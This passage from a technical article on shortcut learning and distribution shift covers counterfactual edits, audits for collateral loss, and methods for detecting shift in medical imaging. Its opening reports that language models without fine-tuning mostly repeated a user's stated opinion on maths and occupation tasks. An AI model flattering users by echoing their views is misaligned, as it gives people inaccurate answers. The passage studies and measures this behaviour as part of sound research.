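| Maths, fine-tuned | 0.077 → 0.676 | 0.583 → 0.676 | 0.964 → 0.676 |
| Occupation, not fine-tuned | 0.762 → 0.792 | 0.789 → 0.792 | 0.814 → 0.792 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.378 → 0.945 | 0.793 → 0.945 | 0.992 → 0.945 |

An AUC of 0.113 is far worse than guessing, so the models without fine-tuning were mostly repeating the user's opinion. Averaging stopped this, but the AUC of 0.609 is still poor because the correction can't add mathematical ability that the models lack.

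The last column shows how much the correction lowers the AUC when Z is a valid predictor. Averaging lowers it from 0.948 to 0.609 if the opinions come from a teacher who is usually right, but may be well worth using if they come from students who have just made the mistakes. The drop was much smaller for occupations because the biographies contained plenty of other evidence. For the fine-tuned models on occupations, averaging and training on balanced data both scored 0.945 when Z was misleading. On maths, balanced training did better (0.791 against 0.676).

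### Edits that change more than Z

The maths edits were exact, because a program only had to replace one sentence. For the biographies, one language model changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and a second judged the result. Automatic checks also rejected rewrites that failed to change the gender words or altered the length too much.

The test data depended on the same editor. Only 48 of the 291 paralegal biographies were originally about men, but the misleading test needed 276 men, so at least 228 were edited biographies of women. Averaging then involved editing them again. Any subtler sign of gender that the editor missed the first time would still have indicated the original gender, which was more helpful in this test. The results may therefore be better than they would be on unedited biographies.

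An editor can also change too much. If it made the women's biographies shorter or described their work in vaguer terms, it would alter the core content, and the average would no longer isolate that content. Checks on one feature may miss such changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses edits to test whether a classifier relies on a surface feature such as the word "never". A program confirms that the feature is gone, and a second language model confirms that the meaning is the same. But when a text contains several suspect features, *UNMASK* removes them together by default, so a change in the prediction can't be traced to one of them. On online comments, it also runs a stricter version that removes one feature and preserves the others.

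The log-odds split also provides a check that needs no labels. If the edits change only Z and the graph is right, switching Z should shift the log-odds by about the same amount in every text. Shifts that vary widely suggest that the editor changed something else, that the text contains mixed features, or that the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A constant shift is weaker evidence, because an editor that makes every text vaguer in the same way could also produce one.

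## Checking whether a correction removed a shortcut or valid signal

Developers usually check a corrected model on held-out examples from the dataset that trained it. If accuracy falls, the model may have stopped using a shortcut, or it may have lost valid signal about the label. In their paper on fair representation learning, Jones and colleagues proved a result that explains why such a test can't show which has happened. It concerns methods that remove information about Z from a model's internal representation, and it uses two definitions:

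- **Effective:** in training, the corrected representation carries no information about Z, while an ordinarily trained one would have carried some.
- **Harmless:** at test time, the corrected representation carries as much information about the label as the whole input does.

### Why a correction cannot be both without a shift

Suppose the training and test data have the same distribution, and a correction is both effective and harmless. Let R be the corrected representation, and let p(X) = P(Y = 1 | X) be the best prediction from the whole input.

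1. The model computes R from X. If R carries as much information about Y as X does, the rest of X adds nothing once R is known, so p can be computed from R alone.
2. R is independent of Z, so anything computed from R is too. Therefore p is independent of Z.
3. An ideal ordinary model keeps only what it needs to compute p, so its representation is also independent of Z. There was nothing to remove, which contradicts the claim that the correction was effective.

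A representation independent of Z can still depend on parts of the input that Z influences. In the earlier anti-causal table, switching 60 predictions in each group made the predictions independent of Z, but the direction of each switch depended on Z. Jones and colleagues argue otherwise in their own proof, but the three steps above don't rely on that claim. The steps also work within each label, so the result extends to conditional penalties.

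In the worked example, the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and Z agrees with it 90% of the time in training. Dropping Z lowers held-out accuracy from 90% to 80%, whether Z is a mark that the next hospital won't use or a symptom that doctors will see everywhere. An unchanged score doesn't show that the correction kept the valid signal, because a model that dropped the core feature and kept Z would still score 90%.

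The third step assumes that the ordinary model is ideal. An ordinary model trained on little data may use Z even when Z is uninformative, which may be why Makar and colleagues' penalty could improve accuracy without a distribution shift.

### Results on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested their result on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They paired each collection with one or more patient attributes, such as age or sex, to give 11 combinations. For each combination, they made three biased versions of the training data by altering half of the sick patients in one group:

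- **Presentation:** they blurred the patients' images.
- **Prevalence:** they left the patients out.
- **Annotation:** they relabelled the patients as healthy.

The study compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which is meant to hide the patient's group, and with a version meant to hide it only among patients with the same label. With five repetitions, the comparison took 660 training runs.

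When the training and test data were random splits of the unaltered images, adversarial training did no better than ordinary training for either group in any of the 11 combinations. It often did worse, especially where the group was hard to identify from the image. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of the group and of the disease may be harder to separate in such images, so removing one damages the other.

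They then trained on the biased versions and tested on unaltered images. Adversarial training improved accuracy for the affected group when the bias was blurring and the group was easy to identify. It helped little with the other two biases, and where the group was hard to identify, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. Hiding the group only within each label produced the same pattern, so a poor choice of independence condition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. There may also have been little bias in the altered data to correct. For example, if 30% of a group were sick, leaving out half of the sick patients would lower that figure only to about 18%.

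These tests rely on the original collections being unbiased, which nobody can confirm. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluations have the same problem, and that a developer who had an unbiased dataset could simply train on it.

### An audit that measures collateral loss

A developer can learn more by changing the link between Y and Z in the test data and comparing the corrected model with a suitable reference:

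1. **Vary the link.** Measure performance at several rates of agreement between Y and Z, including the training rate, no link and a reversed link. Keep P(Y) the same, and don't change which examples represent each combination of Y and Z.
2. **Train a reference model.** Use ordinary training and the same type of model, but with data in which Y and Z are unrelated.
3. **Allow for sample size.** Estimate how well the reference would do with a comparable amount of data.
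4. **Measure the shortfall.** Subtract the corrected model's performance from the reference's at each rate of agreement.
5. **Repeat the training.** Check that the shortfall is larger than the variation between runs. Jones and Glocker trained ten models on mislabelled data and ten on clean data for this purpose.

The first step may not require any new examples. If both labels are equally common and Z agrees equally often with each, then accuracy at agreement rate q is

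q × (accuracy where Y and Z agree) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where they conflict).

Accuracy on the conflicting examples can be imprecise. At 90% agreement, a test set of 1,000 has only 100 such examples, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points.

The table applies the audit to the worked example. The reference model relies on the core feature and scores 80% at every rate.

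| Agreement between Y and Z | Before correction | Clean correction | Correction with collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 70% |

The last column could come from a correction that also reverses the core feature in one case out of six. Both corrections are perfectly stable and greatly improve the worst result, so a developer who checked only stability or worst-case accuracy would approve either. So would one who switched Z in each input and confirmed that the prediction stayed the same. The ten points of collateral loss are visible only by comparison with the reference. Without it, the fall from 90% to 70% in the first row could seem to result entirely from removing a strong shortcut.

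A model trained on data where the shortcut is reversed should not be the reference for judging a correction. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* included such a model, trained in the test environment, where the artificial correlation was reversed. The model did exceptionally well there, but only by relying completely on the reversed correlation.

### Allowing for sample size and missed learning

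The reference often has less training data than the corrected model. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, with equally common labels and 90% agreement between Y and Z. Each conflicting combination then has 500 examples, so dropping examples until all four combinations are equally common leaves only 2,000. A reference trained on these may be so weak that the corrected model matches it even after losing valid signal.

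A model learns less about the core features from 10,000 correlated examples than from 10,000 balanced ones. By the effective sample size formula, the correlated examples are equivalent to about 3,600 balanced ones after weighting. The developer can train the reference on increasing amounts of balanced data and extrapolate its score to 3,600 examples. If the reference scores 77% with 2,000 examples and gains one point with each doubling, it would score about 78% with 3,600. A corrected model that scores 75% is then about three points below the reference, rather than the two points measured with 2,000 examples. This estimate is rough, especially for corrections that don't use weights.

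A shortfall can also occur because the model never learned the valid signal. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Beyond Invariance* that a model that overfits to a shortcut may fail to learn more robust features. This could explain why averaging over edited texts did worse than balanced training on Matton and colleagues' maths test. The model may have learned to repeat the user's opinion instead of checking the solution, so the averaging would have had little valid signal to discard.

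To tell the two explanations apart, a developer can freeze the uncorrected model's representation and train a new final layer on balanced data. If the result matches the reference, the signal was in the model and the correction lost it. If the result is worse, the signal was probably missing, or present in a form that a final layer can't use.

### Graphs that need a different reference

Makar and colleagues' result about risk-invariant predictors justifies this reference for anti-causal tasks in which Y and Z don't cause each other, Y affects the input only through core features that Z leaves alone, and only P(Z|Y) changes. The reference can mislead a developer in several other situations:

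- **Z causes the label, and the population changes.** A model that ignores age would look free of collateral loss even if it had lost valid information about risk. The reference should have access to Z and learn from data with the original P(Y|Z).
- **The task is causal and has a confounder.** Balancing creates a link between Z and the rest of the input, so both the reference and the rebalanced tests are distorted. The developer needs data in which someone set Z independently, for example by editing the inputs without affecting the label.
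- **A feature depends on Y and Z jointly.** The reference may use white fur to recognize hares, and its accuracy will then vary with their habitat. It is not a fair standard for a model that must be invariant.
- **Another shortcut remains.** In the digit task with the green cross, a reference trained on data balanced for the noise alone would still rely on the cross.

Even when the graph fits, a model that adapts to changes in the link at each deployment can outperform the reference, which is only the best of the models that don't adapt. In the worked example, a model given q would be right 90% of the time at both 90% and 10% agreement, because it could reverse the prediction of a feature that is usually wrong. At 50% agreement, its accuracy would be 80%, the same as the reference's.

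Sun and colleagues found this pattern across 21 strengths of the link, on coloured digits and on chest X-rays with sex as Z. The ordinary model got worse as the link moved away from its training value. Models designed to ignore Z performed nearly the same throughout, and models that adapted did best when the link was strong in either direction.

### Testing the assumed shift with labels

The audit simulates an association shift, so its results matter only if the real change is similar. A developer with some labelled examples from the deployment setting can check whether the distributions that should stay the same under the assumed shift have done so.

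Blaas and colleagues compared P(Y|Z) between the two settings for age and heart abnormalities. This comparison helps distinguish a population shift, which leaves P(Y|Z) unchanged, from an association shift, which changes it. Small samples make the comparison weak. If 20 of 100 older patients at a new hospital have heart disease, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%, so failing to find a difference from the training rate would not show that the risk is the same.

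Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, extend this kind of comparison to every variable in the graph. For each variable, they test whether its distribution given its direct causes differs between source and target:

1. Train a classifier to tell source from target using only the variable's causes.
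2. Use its output to weight the examples so that the causes have similar distributions in both settings.
3. Compare the variable's weighted average between the settings, repeating the comparison on random resamples.
4. If the averages differ significantly, add an arrow from the shift node S to the variable.

For images, the tests compare the outputs of a model trained on the source data rather than comparing raw pixels. The tests were applied to two models. One identifies skin conditions and was developed in the United States, then used on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The other predicts long stays in intensive care and was developed in general units, then used in cardiac units.

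| Variable, given its causes | Skin conditions | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Age changed | Both changed |
| Other illnesses | Not tested | 5 of 30 changed |
| Treatments | Not tested | Changed |
| Images, or laboratory results and vital signs | Changed | No significant change |
| Label | 3 of 27 conditions changed | No significant change |

Neither case fits a single kind of shift. In the skin task, the largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. In the intensive care task, the model's records did not include the reason for admission, which probably affected everything else.

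The intensive care results also show why a correction needs testing in the new setting. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in those units, but the gap rose to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

Schrouff and colleagues' tests had a false-positive rate of about 5% on random splits of the same data, as intended, and correctly identified shifts that the researchers had created. But the tests compare averages, so they can miss other changes, and they can't be used on unrecorded variables. The researchers recommend using the tests to find possible problems, not to certify that a relationship is stable.

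### Sensitivity across environments

Sometimes a developer has a finished model and data from several hospitals, but no agreed graph. For this situation, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a score for each feature. They choose one hospital as a reference and replace the feature's values elsewhere with values drawn from that hospital. They record the average size of the change in the model's predictions at each other hospital, then calculate

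score = variance of these averages / (mean of these averages)².

A score of zero is meant to indicate a causal feature, and a positive score a spurious one. Vlontzos and colleagues prove that this works for linear models under restrictive conditions:

- The causal features have the same distribution everywhere, and so does the label given those features.
- The averages of the spurious features shift between environments.
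- There are at least three environments, and the others are not all equally far from the reference.

Shifts must also be large enough to detect in practice. A feature that mixes causal and spurious signal equally can have a score about one-sixteenth that of a purely spurious feature.

Many medical uses do not meet the first condition. For example, if patients are older at some hospitals than at others, age can get a positive score even though it causes the disease. The score can also miss an association shift. In the worked example, Z is 0 and 1 equally often no matter how often it agrees with the label, so a linear model would give Z a score of zero even if the agreement fell from 90% to 10%.

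For a linear model, the feature's weight cancels out of the formula, so reducing it from 5 to 0.01 would not change the score. The score therefore can't show whether a correction reduced the model's reliance on Z. It mainly shows which features' distributions shifted. The average change in predictions, before dividing, measures reliance better.

The score separated causal from spurious features perfectly in simulations that met the conditions. On bike-rental data, the best versions had a precision of 0.75 among the seven features they ranked most causal. Choosing seven at random would average 0.67, since eight of the 12 features counted as causal. One of those eight, temperature, varied widely between environments, contrary to the first condition. On wine data, the best precision was 0.57, compared with 0.55 for random choice. The score may help a developer decide what to investigate, but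 these results don't justify using it alone to keep or remove a feature.

### What unlabelled data can show

Unlabelled inputs can show that something has changed without showing what, as with the hospital's creatinine results. In the worked example, the core feature W agrees with Z 74% of the time in training. Suppose they agree only 50% of the time at deployment. If W is still right 80% of the time, Z must have become uninformative. But the inputs would look the same if Z were still right 90% of the time and W had become uninformative.

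The developer should rely on W in the first case and on Z in the second, and relying on the wrong one is no better than guessing. Fifty labels would almost certainly be enough to tell which case holds, since Z would match about 25 of them in the first case and about 45 in the second.

Sun and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that P(X|Y,Z) has not changed. Their model predicts Y and Z together, and they correct its probabilities for the new setting, Q:

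Q(Y, Z | X) ∝ P(Y, Z | X) × Q(Y, Z) / P(Y, Z).

The method estimates Q(Y,Z) by starting with the training proportions, applying the formula to the unlabelled inputs, averaging the resulting probabilities and repeating until the estimate settles. This extends the earlier correction for prevalence to each combination of label and feature. The method raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2% on bird photographs, but on online comments the adapted model scored 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. It requires labels for Z in training, accurate probabilities and inputs that distinguish the combinations.

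*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to identify the kind of shift from unlabelled images. The method estimates the new prevalence from a model's outputs and resamples the original images to match it. If the differences between the two sets of images disappear, the shift is attributed to prevalence. If differences remain, the appearance of the images has probably changed, and a further comparison of outputs tests whether prevalence has changed too.

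In simulations using X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of the cases in which prevalence and appearance had both changed. Comparing only the model's outputs would have missed many of these changes, and on chest X-rays it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women.

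The method can't identify whether a change in patients or in the scanner made the images look different. It also has no separate category for a change in the link between Y and Z. A hospital that gets a warning still has to inspect its records, ask staff what changed or label some of the new images.

### Signs that the graph is wrong

A surprising audit result may come from a mistake in the graph or from a badly tuned correction. The table lists suggested first checks.

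| Pattern | Possible mistake | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy still falls as the link weakens, such as 87%, 75%, 63% | Z leaves another trace in the input | Add the trace and extend the correction to it |
| Accuracy rises as the link reverses, such as 66%, 81%, 96% | The correction removed all correlation with Z in an anti-causal task | Recheck whether Y causes X; if so, require independence within each label |
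| Accuracy is constant but below the reference | The correction removed a mediator or a mixed feature | Add the feature and keep any stable path through it |
| One combination of Y and Z does badly even after balancing | Another feature is correlated with the label | Look for that feature and balance or penalize it too |
| P(Y \| Z) is the same in both settings, but P(Z) differs | Z may cause the label, and the developer treated it as a shortcut | Recheck the arrow between Z and Y, and consider giving Z to the model |
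| A variable differs between settings even given its causes | The graph lacks a shift arrow or a common cause | Add the arrow, or record the missing cause |
| The model passes the simulated tests but fails at a new site | The simulated shift was not the one that occurred | Compare P(Y), P(Z \| Y) and P(X \| Y, Z) at that site |

After revising the graph, the developer should repeat the audit on examples that did not prompt the revision. With enough attempts, some graph will fit one test set by chance.
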